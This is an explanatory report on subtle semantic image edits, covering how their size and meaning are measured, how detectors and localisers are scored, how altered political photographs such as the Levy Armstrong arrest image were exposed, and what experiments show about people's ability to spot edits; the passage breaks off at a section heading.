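# Subtle semantic image edits and the limits of manipulation detection

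## What counts as a subtle semantic edit, and how its size is measured

In January 2026 the White House posted a photograph of the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights attorney from Minneapolis, in which she is crying. The Homeland Security Secretary's account had already posted the original, which shows no tears (Fortune, 2026). A subtle semantic edit like this one changes a small or inconspicuous part of a real photograph (the original), and so changes what a viewer takes it to show. "Semantic" means "to do with meaning". Such edits are difficult to deal with because most of what a sceptical viewer might check about the picture is true, including, in this case, that the arrest happened.

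In wholesale fabrication, unlike a subtle edit, an AI model makes the entire scene, which may contain many errors. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WildAIGC-Bench*, collected 600 AI-made or edited images that had circulated online. One is an aerial view of a hurricane-damaged hospital in Jamaica, which anyone with a map could refute because the buildings do not match the hospital's actual layout.

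A genuine photograph presented with a false claim, such as the wrong date, contains no edit, and Yu and colleagues did not count such pictures as fakes. Cropping is a borderline case. Images that spread in Australia seemed to show Prime Minister Anthony Albanese speaking in front of First Nations flags with no national flag, but the national flag was just outside the frame, according to *Close crop to blame in Albanese false flag claims*, a fact-check by the Australian news agency AAP. In another Australian case, someone altered the picture itself. A journalist's photograph of the Victorian premier shows four flags behind her, but a doctored version on Facebook showed other flags, according to AAP's *Victorian Premier targeted with false flag disinformation*.

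Cosmetic retouching changes a face but not the event shown. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on official Israeli photographs in which the face of Sara Netanyahu, the prime minister's wife, had been retouched. The head of the Government Press Office saw nothing illegal in touching up photos but wanted openness about it. The line between retouching and a semantic edit is blurry because it depends on what viewers conclude. Thompson (2026), in *Fact Check*, traced a picture of Donald Trump with thin, dishevelled hair to an Associated Press photograph in which his hair is much fuller. The edit changed only his appearance, as retouching does, but the picture circulated as evidence of how the president looked on 8 May 2026.

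### What the edits change

Gupta, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Multiverse Through Deepfakes*, built a set of about 758,000 edited photographs of people and sorted them by what had changed. About a third changed only a person, a fifth changed only the scene, and a sixth changed only an object connected to a person. The rest combined these kinds of edit.

Edits to a person include changes to expression, gaze and body. Changing an expression alters what someone seems to feel. In one of Gupta and colleagues' examples, an edit gives a passenger on a boat trip a startled look. Changing gaze takes even fewer pixels, and turning a listener's eyes away from the speaker makes attention look like boredom. Edits to the body include the Trump picture and an older case in which the Australian broadcaster Nine News aired a photograph of a woman MP with enlarged breasts. Firstpost's *'Enlarged boobs'*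 reports that the channel blamed automation in Photoshop, and that Adobe, which makes Photoshop, replied that any such change needed human approval. The dispute about intent does not affect the classification, because viewers saw the same false body either way.

Changing a person's clothing in a photograph can imply an accusation. An original photograph shows Australia's communications minister, Anika Wells, in a white blazer and simple jewellery, while the edited version shows her in a Gucci-style jacket beside what looks like a Louis Vuitton handbag. One Facebook user commented, "Cost of living crisis? What cost of living crisis," according to AAP's *Govt minister targeted in AI-generated designer outfit smear*. Lee's *Photo of Labor ministers wearing high-end fashion is an AI counterfeit* reports that another edit put designer outfits on four ministers in parliament.

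An edit can add or remove objects. Yu and colleagues' collection includes a real photograph of a Mumbai flyover to which someone added a bus, apparently stuck where the lanes narrow. It also includes a photograph of a storefront from which someone removed two parked vehicles. The person who submitted that picture offered it as proof that a fire hazard was gone. An edit can also add a person, as in a collage from the same collection that places a football official at two matches. Other edits change written text. A new date on a banner, for example, changes which event the picture records. When Gupta and colleagues had an AI model propose such text edits, they required it to specify both the words to remove and their replacements.

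Changes to skin tone are hard to classify. The White House version of the arrest photograph also darkened Levy Armstrong's skin, according to *Beware* (2026), a post on Deeplinks, the blog of the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation. Researchers often sort image changes by technique. *Tell-Tale Watermarks for Explanatory Reasoning in Synthetic Media Forensics* (2025), for instance, separates semantic changes, which put new content into a region, from photometric changes to colour and geometric changes to viewpoint. Darkening skin is photometric under that scheme, but viewers may still draw conclusions about the person from it, so a definition of semantic edits based on technique would miss it.

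### Size in pixels and size in meaning

Take a photograph of 4000 by 3000 pixels, 12 million in all. A face 300 pixels wide and 400 high occupies 120,000 of them, or 1%. Put a smile on that face at the scene of an accident and the story reverses. The sky in the same photograph may fill 40% of the frame, and recolouring it from grey to blue will usually change nothing that anyone would dispute, though the edit covers forty times the area. (Usually: if the picture is supposed to prove that smoke hung over a city, the sky is the evidence.)

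An edit's share of the image is a safer measure of its size than a pixel count, because the count depends on the image's resolution. *From Masks to Pixels and Meaning* (Shang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a large test set of edited photographs, classifies an edit as small if it alters fewer than 23,000 pixels, about 7.5% of a 640 by 480 image, and as large from 50,000 pixels up. It discards edits of 2,480 pixels or fewer as negligible. If every pixel of the 120,000-pixel face changed, the edit would count as large. If the whole photograph were shrunk to 640 by 480, the same face would cover about 3,000 pixels, and the edit would barely exceed the cutoff for negligible.

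Comparing pixels can also fail to show that an object was replaced. Shang and colleagues found that replacing a black oven with a similar-looking one left almost no difference between the two images. They dropped cases like this from the test set when the altered pixels overlapped too little with the target region. This keeps their labels clean but also removes some of the subtlest edits.

*What Generation Knows* (2026) demonstrates the opposite. For each edit that changes meaning, it builds a control image by altering the original only in the region the edit changed, with the same average pixel difference. These alterations do not move, reshape, add or redraw the subject, so only the edit changes the meaning.

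Measuring the pixel half of this is arithmetic. Measuring the meaning half is harder, and researchers have gone about it in different ways.

In *Semi-Truths*, Pal, Kruk and colleagues (2024) scored about 1.47 million AI-edited images separately for area and for meaning. For area, they compare the edited image with the original pixel by pixel, ignore faint differences, join neighbouring changed pixels into patches, discard specks and divide the remaining area by the size of the image. For meaning, they first have a language model make a small, medium or large change to the photograph's caption, or to the label of one object in it, and then have an image model edit the picture to match. Because neither model follows instructions reliably, they also score the result. LPIPS and DreamSim, two neural-network measures, estimate how different the two images look, and a sentence comparison estimates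 how much the caption changed. On each score, the lowest quarter of edits counts as small and the highest quarter as large, so "small" is relative to the rest of the collection.

Pal and colleagues checked these scores against people's ratings of the difference between original and edited images. People could choose "not much", "some" or "a lot", with "a lot" reserved for differences that change the overall understanding of the image. The ratings correlated at 0.46 with edited area, 0.14 with LPIPS and below 0.10 with the scores left out of the published comparison, which include DreamSim and the sentence comparison. Edited area therefore accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the ratings, and the scores meant to capture meaning account for even less. The survey probably overstates how well area predicts the ratings, because it excluded any target region that covered less than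 5% of its image, which would rule out the smiling face.

Tan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Manipulation Localization*, start before the edit, by looking for the part of a photograph on which its meaning most depends. Their procedure runs as follows:

1. Software outlines the main subject of the photograph and divides it into three to five candidate regions.
2. It covers one region at a time, and a captioning model describes each partly covered picture.
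3. A language model compares each new caption with the caption of the full photograph. It checks first whether the subject is still the same. If so, it checks whether the subject's state, attributes or actions have changed.
4. The region whose loss does most damage to the description of the subject ranks highest, and people review the choice.

Tan and colleagues chose where to edit an image by covering different regions and checking how its caption changed. If the full caption is "a soldier salutes an officer", covering the boots leaves it unchanged. Covering the raised hand changes the action, giving "a soldier stands beside an officer". Covering the uniform may change the subject, giving "a man stands beside an officer". A change of subject outranks the others, and the amount of rewording does not matter. An image model then edits the region that caused the highest-ranked change. Tan and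 colleagues produced 4,899 images this way, and they argue that where someone edits matters more than how much.

The method captures something that area cannot, but it searches only inside the main subject, so it would probably miss the parked vehicles at the storefront and the flags behind the premier. It also depends on what captions mention. If the captioning model writes "a woman walks beside a policeman" whether or not her face is visible, the method will rank her expression as unimportant.

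Gupta and colleagues assessed the effect of edits more directly. They gave each original and its edit to Gemini, Google's vision-language model (an AI model that takes images and text and answers in text), and had it describe how the change might affect a viewer's reading of emotion, character, power relations and story. Gemini rated about 81% of the edits as a mild ethical concern, 14.2% as moderate and 0.3% as severe. These are the right questions to ask about an edit, but the answers came from a model, and no automatic score can yet reliably replace the judgement of a person who sees the picture in context.

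### How one sentence produces an edit

Older AI editing tools required the user to outline a region, called a mask, which the model then filled. Current editors take a photograph and an instruction such as "make the man on the left smile". The model turns both into numbers that encode content, roughly that there is a man at a lectern with a neutral mouth. It then generates a picture that matches the original except for the requested change and its effects, such as the creases around the eyes that go with a smile. *UniEdit-I* (2025) describes this as editing an image's concepts instead of its pixel values. Some tools paste only the new patch into the original, while others redraw every pixel.

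A model can write the edit instructions. Gupta and colleagues had a vision-language model identify the most important person in each photograph and propose minimal changes that would make that person seem naive, nonchalant, proud, remorseful or inexperienced, plus one that would change a fact. They sent each proposal to an image editor with the instruction "Do not change anything else in the image." Model fees for the whole set were about 4,000 dollars, or roughly half a cent per edited image.

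*Beyond Image-Text Pairs* (2026) uses an even simpler method. A language model swaps a word or phrase in a caption, and the image editor receives a one-sentence templated instruction to replace the old item with the new one. Another model then compares both captions with both images to check that the edit changed the meaning as intended.

The wording of an editing instruction also controls how odd the result looks. In *Can You Find the Edit When Nothing Looks Wrong?*, Zhuang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave editors two instructions for the same target in the same photograph. One was for a replacement that fits the scene, and the other was for one that doesn't, such as a traffic barrier in place of a chair at a formal dining table. A subtle semantic edit nearly always fits the scene.

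### Detection, localisation, provenance and their scores

Detection means deciding whether an image is authentic or altered. A whole-image detector does this by giving the image a single score for how likely it is to be AI-made or edited. Localisation means marking the manipulated pixels, and a tool that does this is a forgery localiser. Provenance means establishing where a file came from and what has happened to it since, using evidence such as an invisible watermark, a signed record attached to the file, or the original photograph.

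Suppose a detector scores 1,000 edited and 1,000 authentic photographs and flags those that score above 0.5. If it flags 700 of the edited ones, its true-positive rate, which many papers call recall, is 70%. If it also flags 50 of the authentic ones, its false-positive rate is 5%. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both rates. Yu and colleagues use balanced accuracy, which averages the true-positive rate with the share of authentic images not flagged. Here that is the average of 70% and 95%, or 82.5%.

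AUC is the chance that the detector gives a random edited image a higher score than a random authentic one, so it does not depend on a threshold. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% means every edited image scores higher than every authentic one. A high AUC does not guarantee good decisions. If every edited photograph scored 0.3 and every authentic one 0.1, the AUC would be 100%, but a threshold of 0.5 would miss every edit.

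For localisation, plain accuracy is useless on small edits. With the 1% face, a localiser that marked nothing at all would be right about 99% of the pixels. Two other scores avoid this by ignoring the pixels that a localiser correctly leaves unmarked:

- Overlap score (IoU) = area in both the predicted and the true region ÷ area in either
- Pixel F1 = 2 × area in both ÷ (predicted area + true area)

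If a localiser marks a box of the right size but 100 pixels too far to one side, the two regions share 80,000 pixels and together cover 160,000, which gives an overlap score of 0.5 and a pixel F1 of 0.67. Marking the entire photograph would find all of the edit but give an overlap of 0.01 and an F1 of 0.02. In one pair from Zhuang and colleagues, the localiser ObjectFormer reached an overlap of 0.876 on the replacement that didn't fit the scene and 0.446 on the one that did. Across nine localisers and three photograph collections, average overlap was lower for edits that fitted the scene in 26 of 27 comparisons.

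Both scores depend on how the tester defines the true region. Many test sets use the mask that guided the editor. Shang and colleagues compared such masks with the actual differences between original and edited images, and found untouched pixels inside the masks and altered pixels outside them. Scoring against the mask therefore penalises a localiser for correctly marking an altered pixel outside it. Shang and colleagues instead label a pixel as edited when its value differs from the original by more than a set threshold, so the size of the true region depends on the threshold. Overlap scores from two test sets are comparable only if both define that region in the same way.

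## Altered political photographs and how each was exposed

### The arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong

The picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong in tears is unusually well documented because two US government accounts published different versions of it half an hour apart. Levy Armstrong had helped lead a protest that interrupted a service at Cities Church in St Paul, Minnesota, on 18 January 2026. One of the church's pastors is also a local official of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), and an ICE officer had shot and killed Renee Good earlier that month. Federal agents arrested Levy Armstrong on 22 January.

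That morning, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem posted a photograph on X of Levy Armstrong being arrested, with her hands behind her back and a neutral expression. About thirty minutes later, the White House posted the same photograph, altered to show Armstrong with her mouth open, her forehead wrinkled and tears streaming down her face, according to Digital Journal. A caption on the image called her a "far-left agitator" who had orchestrated "church riots". The post did not disclose the change, according to the Daily Herald's *White House shares doctored image portraying arrested church protester in tears*. CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest* reports that Vice President JD Vance then reposted the altered version.

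Levy Armstrong objected to both the tears and the apparent darkening of her skin. In *Trump officials used AI to distort a photo of an anti-ICE activist*, an opinion column in The Philadelphia Inquirer, she compares the darkened skin and exaggerated features to the "Sambo" and "mammy" caricatures of Black people and complains that the edit made her look hysterical.

X users began replying that the picture looked manipulated. The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* then used several image search engines to show that the calm version had first appeared on the web in Noem's posts and the crying version on the White House account. The Intercept updated its article at 5:27 that afternoon, so the exposure took less than a day.

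Two copies of one photograph with different faces prove that someone altered at least one of them, but not which. The order of posting suggested that the White House version was the altered one, and people who had been at the arrest provided further evidence. Levy Armstrong's lawyer, Jordan Kushner, told The Intercept that he was there and that she was calm and did not cry. His account is weak evidence because she is his client, but the next day she released a video that her husband, Marques Armstrong, had shot. Brook and Raza (2026), in *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images*, describe more than seven minutes of footage in which agents handcuff her and lead her into a government vehicle. She argues with the agents about abuse of power and never appears to cry.

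The video also shows an agent filming her. She asked him not to, and he said that the footage was "not going to be on Twitter" and that the agents did not want to create a false narrative.

The technical evidence was weaker than the human evidence. Google's watermark checker gave The Intercept contradictory answers in different tests. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told CBS News that the picture was probably edited with AI but that it was unclear how. Unlike the other accounts, the Inquirer column says Noem's account also posted the altered image. CBS News and The Intercept both reported on the day that Noem had posted the unaltered one, and The Intercept's searches support their reports.

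The White House did not contest any of this. When CBS News asked whether the photograph was altered, the press office sent a link to a post by Kaelan Dorr, the deputy communications director: "Enforcement of the law will continue. The memes will continue." Khaleej Times' *White House X account alters protester photo to add tears* (2026) treats this reply as an indirect acknowledgement of the edit.

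Lawyers disagreed about how the picture could affect her case. Kushner told CBS News that it was prejudicing the potential jury pool. Jeffrey Lichtman, a defence attorney with experience of high-profile federal trials, thought it could conceivably do so, because she looks weak and scared in it and some people might take that for guilt. He would have used the picture as evidence of a political prosecution. Ron Kuby, a veteran civil rights lawyer, told The Intercept that he would work hard to prevent a repeat but did not expect a judge to dismiss the charges or impose a meaningful sanction. For him, the outrage was that she was being federally prosecuted for what he regarded as simple disorderly conduct. Kuby and Lichtman could both be right, because an edit can affect how jurors see a defendant without giving a judge sufficient grounds to act.

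### Trump beside Xi Jinping

On 23 September 2026 Donald Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, on the tarmac at Joint Base Andrews in Maryland. A B-1 bomber flew over while Trump was saluting, and he winced. The next morning he posted a picture of the scene on his platform, Truth Social, with the words "Only Trump", in which he salutes with a composed face.

Madsen (2026), in *Trump delte manipuleret billede*, an article in the Danish newspaper B.T., lists the other differences from the genuine photographs. One of Trump's gloves is missing, and the aircraft, Xi's appearance and parts of the background have changed. The woman behind Trump, US chief of protocol Monica Crowley, has a different face and different clothes. Abravanel (2026), in *Donald Trump Posts Doctored Photo*, describes the real Crowley as a 58-year-old with her hair blowing across her face, and her replacement as a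 younger, stone-faced blonde woman whose hair is perfectly still.

Many viewers thought, judging by the resemblance, that the new face was that of Natalie Harp, Trump's 35-year-old executive assistant. Some accused Harp, who reportedly helps with his social media, of putting herself in the picture. Madsen reports that nobody knew who had made the changes, and neither Trump nor the White House had commented by the evening of 25 September, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump posts AI generated image showing altered Xi Jinping arrival scene*.

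The swapped face, the change that drew the most attention, could have been an accident. The altered photograph is also missing a glove, a change that nobody trying to flatter Trump would have reason to request. Changes like that would be expected if an AI editor redrew the whole photograph to remove the wince, and a model that redraws a bystander may well give her someone else's face. The published evidence fits either a deliberate or an accidental swap.

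Exposure took a few hours at most. By 10:15 on the morning of the post, Raw Story's *'Where's Melania?' Trump pic raises eyebrows* (2026) was quoting observers who had compared the picture with a Reuters photograph, which showed Crowley in the new woman's place. Others had zoomed in on malformed service members in the background. Large broadcasters took longer to reach a conclusion. ntv's *Trump soll Staatsbesuchs-Foto mit KI manipuliert haben* (2026) reported on 26 September that experts assumed AI was involved. On 28 September, Artuch's *Trump vuelve a publicar una imagen falsa editada con IA* (2026), from the fact-checking desk of the Spanish public broadcaster RTVE, concluded that someone had manipulated the image with AI.

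Even people looking for edits missed the altered face. The Daily Beast's *Trump Makes Baffling Edit to His Big Moment*, published at 11:05 the same morning, points out the vanished wince and glove but does not mention the woman. The journalist Aaron Rupar, who had shared the picture, wrote afterwards that it contained more AI "slop" than he had noticed when he posted it. The missing glove was easy to catch because a man saluting in one glove looks odd, but a blonde official standing behind the president looks normal, so only someone who knew Crowley or had the other photograph could tell that the face had been changed.

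Viewers also reported edits that were probably not there. One counted three arms on Trump, and another replied that the third belonged to Melania Trump, who was standing behind him. Several outlets wrote that someone had digitally removed both first ladies. The Daily Beast gives a simpler explanation, that Trump chose one of the few photographs in which neither was visible, and the stray arm supports it. If so, the camera angle accounts for their absence, as it does for the cropped flag in the Albanese picture.

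### A taller official, a bow and a new map

A tall Chinese official met Vladimir Putin when he landed in China on 17 November 2026. The Kremlin published a photograph by Vladimir Smirnov of the Russian state news agency TASS, and the Russian embassy in Washington posted it the same day. Two days later an X account, @archer_rs, posted a version in which the official towers over Putin. The account claimed that the Chinese had deliberately sent their tallest man.

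An altered photograph exaggerated the height difference between Vladimir Putin and a Chinese official. Lead Stories' *FAKE Photo Shows Huge Height Difference Between Vladimir Putin And Chinese Official* (2026) debunked it on the day it appeared. The American fact-checking site found the Kremlin's copy, in which the difference is smaller, and a separate Getty Images photograph consistent with the Kremlin's. Two online AI detectors also rated a screenshot of the altered version at least 99% likely to contain AI-generated material.

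This edit is hard to dispute because the real official is tall. The New York Post identified him as Cai Qi and gave his height as about 6 feet 1 inch and Putin's as somewhere between 5 feet 5 and 5 feet 7, a difference of six to eight inches. On the day the edit appeared, the newspaper was running the same story, that China had sent its tallest official to tower over Putin, with a genuine photograph. People who believed the fake were right about who was taller but wrong about the size of the difference.

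Another picture showed Trump bowing to Xi as they shook hands in Beijing on 14 May 2026. The Ukrainian fact-checking organisation StopFake checked live footage of the welcome from the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV and from news agencies, in which Trump steps out of his car, walks over and shakes hands without bowing. *FAKE Photo Shows Trump Bowing To Xi As They Shake Hands* (Payne, 2026) also relied on video, and noted that the clasped fingers in the picture were blended and warped. Because the video showed the whole greeting, it could be used in place of an original photo to establish that the bow did not happen.

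In January 2026 Trump shared an altered White House photograph of his August 2025 meeting with European leaders. The original shows a map of Ukraine in the room. The edited version replaces it with a map of North America that marks Canada, Greenland and Venezuela as US territory, according to *Trump shares altered map depicting US Control Over Canada, Greenland, Venezuela*. The swap changes what the leaders seem to be discussing, but it hardly deceives anyone, since everyone knows Canada is not a US territory.

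### Three earlier cases

In May 2023 Indian police detained wrestlers who were marching on the new parliament building in Delhi to protest alleged sexual harassment by the head of their federation. Two of them, Vinesh and Sangeeta Phogat, took a selfie with other detainees in a police vehicle. They look grim in the original, but opponents of the protest passed around a version in which they are smiling, which made the protest look like a stunt. A fellow protester, the wrestler Bajrang Punia, denounced the smiling version the same day, and the original was already online for comparison.

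In January 2024, Nine News broadcast an altered photograph of Georgie Purcell, a member of the Victorian parliament. The edit enlarged her breasts and turned her dress into a top and skirt with a bare midriff. Purcell exposed it by posting the broadcast image beside the original, and the channel apologised within a day. People are often the quickest to spot edits like this in photographs of themselves, since they know what they wore.

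In April 2025 Trump posted a photograph of himself holding a printed picture of the hand of Kilmar Abrego Garcia, whom the United States had wrongly deported to El Salvador. In the picture, the knuckles carry four tattooed symbols, and above them are the characters M, S, 1 and 3, the name of a criminal gang. Other photographs of his hand, including some from his meeting with a US senator the day before the post, show the symbols without the characters. Whoever added the characters may have meant them as a caption giving a supposed meaning for each symbol, but an annotation has the same effect as a forgery when a viewer takes it for part of the scene. In a television interview at the end of the month, Trump insisted that the characters were tattoos.

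### Mockery, flattery, carelessness and deception

Nobody can determine motive from a picture, but we can separate these cases fairly well by asking how much of the poster's point still holds once everyone knows about the edit.

Altered images meant to mock or boast keep most of their effect after being exposed. Trump's map, a provocation about Canada and Greenland, is just as provocative to someone who knows it is fake. The Putin picture loses a little more of its effect because its joke depends on an exaggerated height difference, but the official is still taller than Putin.

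A flattering edit loses its value once it is exposed. An edit that replaces a wince with a composed face under a bomber is useful only while people believe it, and once they have seen the original, the edit is more embarrassing than the wince. The retouched official photographs of Sara Netanyahu are another example of flattering edits.

Nine News had nothing to gain from a false picture of Purcell, so the alteration looks like carelessness. Even if Adobe is right that a person must have approved the change, that person may have approved it without looking properly, which would still be careless.

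The altered picture of smiling wrestlers was supposed to prove that the protest was insincere. Once the smiles are shown to be fake, the picture is instead evidence about the people who spread it.

How to classify the arrest photograph is disputed, because the White House treated it as mockery. There is some support for this defence. The administration's accounts had posted cartoonish AI images for months, so regular followers had reason to expect invention. Noem had also already published the unaltered photograph, which would be odd if the government hoped to pass off a fake. *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Zach Henry, a Republican communications consultant, in defence of such posts. He argues that people who are always online will recognise a meme at once, and that older relatives who don't will ask their children or grandchildren about it. He also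 welcomes a fierce reaction because it helps the post spread.

Henry effectively concedes the main objection when he says his older relatives ask about the picture "because it looks real". People with nobody to ask will go on believing it. David Rand, a professor of information science at Cornell University, told Huamani that the purpose of the arrest picture was much more ambiguous than that of the earlier cartoons. To him, calling it a meme looked like an attempt to pass it off as a joke and avoid criticism for posting manipulated media. Nothing in the original post indicated that the picture was a joke, and Dorr called it a meme only after people had complained.

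Katherine Ognyanova, a communication researcher, spoke to PolitiFact about earlier videos, including one that showed the White House budget director as the Grim Reaper. She said such videos make a splash, and if anyone asks, the president can call them a joke, parody or satire. That is a good answer for the Grim Reaper video, because nobody forms a false belief about the budget director from it.

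The arrest picture differs because its mockery depends on the false claim that a defiant activist broke down when agents came for her. Michael Spikes, who researches media literacy at Northwestern University, told Huamani that altered images from credible sources fix an idea of what is happening in people's minds instead of showing what is actually happening. A caricature does this openly through its style, but a photograph with added tears looks like a record of an event. On the survival test, the arrest picture is closer to the smiling wrestlers than to the map.

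### Why nearly every case has an original

Eight of the edits above had a political subject and a documented exposure: the tears, the tarmac, the tall official, the bow, the map, the wrestlers, Purcell and the knuckles. In six of them, someone produced the original or, for the tarmac, what observers took to be the original. Footage of the handshake and other photographs of the hand exposed the other two. Comparison with a genuine photograph also exposed the Australian edits involving the Victorian premier's flags and Anika Wells's designer jacket, and the American edit involving Trump's thin hair. Witnesses mattered most where the subject could object, as Purcell and Levy Armstrong could.

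Software played a supporting role in the eight exposures, none of which rests on a detector alone. In the Putin case, the detectors' results were consistent with the Kremlin's photograph, and the watermark check on the arrest picture gave contradictory results. In both cases, the unaltered photograph was already public.

In September 2026, images of Trump kissing Harp on a golf course drew millions of views. They were entirely fabricated, so there was no unedited version to find. Nover and Waldvogel (2026), in *Images of Trump kissing Natalie Harp went viral*, report that the Washington Post traced them to their first appearance on a Monday, found no clear origin, and relied on detection tools from OpenAI and Google and on visible errors. A commenter had spotted a hand with six fingers. This method works only if the image contains a mistake or a trace that a tool can detect. A subtle edit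 leaves most of the photograph real, so there are fewer mistakes to find.

The record of altered political photographs contains only edits that somebody exposed, so it can't show that such edits are usually exposed within a day because the original turns up. For an edit to enter the record, someone has to suspect it and then prove the suspicion right. A public original makes the proof easy, and it often prompts the suspicion as well, when a person who has seen one version comes across the other. An edit without a public original may be exposed only if it is clumsy.

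A made-up example shows how much the record of exposed edits could mislead. Suppose that 100 edited photographs circulate in a year, 40 with a public original and 60 without. Fact-checkers expose 36 of the first group (90%) and 3 of the second (5%). The published record then holds 39 cases, 92% of which have a public original. The other 61 edits go unexposed, 57 of them without an original, yet a reader of the record would think that originals nearly always exist and that edits are nearly always exposed. Nobody knows the true figures, which could be much better or much worse.

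The same filter makes exposure look faster than it is. The quick cases here were exposed quickly because the unaltered picture was online before the edited one, by half an hour in Levy Armstrong's case, a day in Trump's and two days in Putin's. Slow cases, such as an edit uncovered after three years when a photographer opens an old archive, are missing because nobody has found them yet.

Fame also makes an altered photograph easier to expose, because there are often many similar pictures to compare it with. Several news agencies photographed Trump and Xi on the tarmac, and different outlets credited the comparison picture to Reuters, Getty Images or AFP. A private citizen at a traffic stop or a local council meeting may appear in only one photograph, and the person who took it may be the person who edits it.

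The altered photograph of Levy Armstrong's arrest came close to going unexposed, because the evidence against it existed partly by luck. She is a lawyer with a public profile, but the photograph came from the government that was prosecuting her. If Noem had posted nothing that morning and the White House had published only the crying version, the video from Levy Armstrong's husband would still have contradicted it. Without that video, the only evidence against an official photograph of a real arrest would have been the word of a defendant and her lawyer, along with a watermark checker that gave two different answers.

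## What viewers notice and what small edits make them believe

Most people who come across an altered photograph never see the original. They may look at the picture for only a second or two, and nobody has told them to be suspicious. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested whether people can spot edits, but under much easier conditions. There are fewer studies of how unnoticed edits affect viewers' opinions and memories.

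### Judging a photograph without its original

In *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?*, Nightingale, Wade and Watson (2017) edited photographs by hand in five ways. They airbrushed a face, added or removed an object, distorted the geometry of the scene, gave something the wrong shadow, or did all four at once. In their first experiment, 707 volunteers each judged ten photographs online, half of them edited. There was no time limit, and nobody saw the same scene twice.

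The volunteers caught 60% of the edited photographs and correctly identified 72% of the originals, when guessing would have given 50% on each. Anyone who called a photograph edited then had to click on the altered part in a grid of nine squares. They located 45% of the edits, compared with 24% expected from random clicking.

The second experiment had 659 new volunteers and used photographs that Nightingale had taken herself, to be sure they were unaltered. This time people caught 65% of the edits but also wrongly suspected 42% of the originals. They had to point to a likely edit in every photograph, including those they thought were authentic, which may have made them more suspicious but did not make them better at telling edited photographs from originals. On 18% of the edited photographs, they correctly said that something was wrong but pointed to the wrong place. A viewer might, for example,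 reject a picture of a crying prisoner because an officer's sleeve looks odd, without noticing that the tears were added.

With the same error rates, viewers' judgments would be much less useful outside the laboratory, because most photographs are not deceptive. If 10 of every 1,000 photographs in someone's feed contained a deceptive edit, at the rates in the first experiment they would flag 6 of those 10 and about 277 of the 990 authentic ones. About 98% of the flagged photographs would be authentic.

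People are bad at noticing changes to a picture even when they see both versions. In the "change blindness" experiments that Nightingale and colleagues review, the screen alternates between an original picture and a changed one, with a brief blank in between. Viewers often need many alternations to find the change, and some miss changes even when the pictures are side by side. The usual explanation is that people don't store a detailed copy of a scene, so they notice a change only if they are attending to that part of it.

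A viewer who sees only the edited photograph has a harder task than one who can compare it with the original. A woman under arrest could be calm or weeping, and nothing else in the scene determines which the camera recorded. The viewer can only judge whether her expression is plausible, and in a competent edit it is. Detecting the edit then depends on a visible flaw in the editing or on outside knowledge about the person or event.

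Viewers make little use of physical flaws. Hany Farid and Mary Bravo showed people simple computer-generated scenes in an experiment described in *Can people detect errors in shadows and reflections?* (Nightingale, Wade and colleagues, 2019). Almost everyone noticed when shadows ran in opposite directions, but people did only slightly better than chance when the lights were on the same side of the room. Nightingale and colleagues followed this up with seven experiments and found that larger errors were easier to detect, but detection remained poor overall.

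The amount of physical change matters more consistently. In the second of the 2017 experiments, the average colour and brightness difference between an edited photograph and its original correlated at 0.80 with the share of people who caught the edit. The correlation was only 0.34 in the first experiment, possibly because file compression had added noise to the measurement. Viewers never saw both versions of a photograph, so they couldn't compare them directly. Nightingale and colleagues suggest that bigger changes depart further from what people expect a scene to look like. If so, a subtle semantic edit is harder to notice because it changes few pixels and leaves the scene looking ordinary.

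### Edits made with AI

Nightingale edited her photographs by hand. More recent experiments have used AI editors, and people catch their work at similar or lower rates.

In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) compared two versions of the same edits. In a full regeneration, the AI model redraws the whole image, so every pixel changes slightly even though only one thing looks different. In a spliced edit, only the changed patch is new and every other pixel comes from the original. The researchers showed 153 people 20 images each, one at a time, and asked whether each was real or edited. People correctly identified 71.6% of the real photographs, 63.8% of the full regenerations and 56.2% of the spliced edits. When the edited region was small, they identified 61.2% of the full regenerations and 54.3% of the spliced edits. They also mistook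 28.4% of the real photographs for edits, so they could tell spliced edits from real photographs to some extent, but not well.

The new content was identical in both versions, so viewers must have caught the extra edits by noticing something in the rest of the picture. Nebioglu and colleagues found the biggest gap in portraits where the edit lay outside the face. People caught 70.6% of those edits when the model had redrawn the whole image and 55.1% when it hadn't, because redrawing had slightly damaged the face. There was almost no gap in indoor scenes without faces. The altered picture of Trump and Xi on the tarmac fits this pattern, since some observers became suspicious after zooming in on malformed service members in the background. Pasting only the new face into the original would have left those service members intact.

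The image models in that experiment were several years old by 2026, so the results probably overstate how well people would do against current ones. *CannyEdit* (2025), which introduces a newer editing method, supports this. In its test, 137 people saw an edited image next to a real one and had to pick the edited one. General users were right 49.2% of the time, and people with training or experience in AI images were right 42% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The test had screened out people who were poor at the task. However, the method's inventors ran the test themselves and had an interest in that result. The same users identified images from rival editing methods 76% to 89% of the time, so people can do well when the editing is poor.

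Average accuracy also hides large differences between edits. For *SAGI* (2025), a large collection of AI-edited photographs, 42 people judged 1,000 images, half of them unaltered. A vision-language model had sorted the edited ones by how likely they were to fool a person. People correctly identified 74% of the edits rated unconvincing but only 35% of those rated deceptive. When they drew a box around the part they suspected, the average overlap score on the deceptive edits was 0.13. Overall accuracy was about two-thirds, similar to most of the other experiments. The low accuracy on deceptive edits matters because anyone trying to deceive the public can generate ten versions and post the most convincing one.

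*How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) analyses the largest test, an online quiz run by Microsoft. About 12,500 players made 287,000 judgments in one week of August 2024, and 62% of the judgments were correct. Players were right less than half the time on real photographs in which AI had replaced one object, but the quiz was not designed to compare kinds of fake, so this figure is only suggestive. These edits were also unusual. The software described the object it had cut out and generated a replacement from that description, so a chair typically became another chair and players had little change in meaning to notice. The three images that players most often misjudged were all genuine. The hardest, which only 12.6% of players got right, shows American troops in Afghanistan with a helicopter whose rotor blades seem frozen by the camera's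 fast shutter.

### Looking straight at an edit

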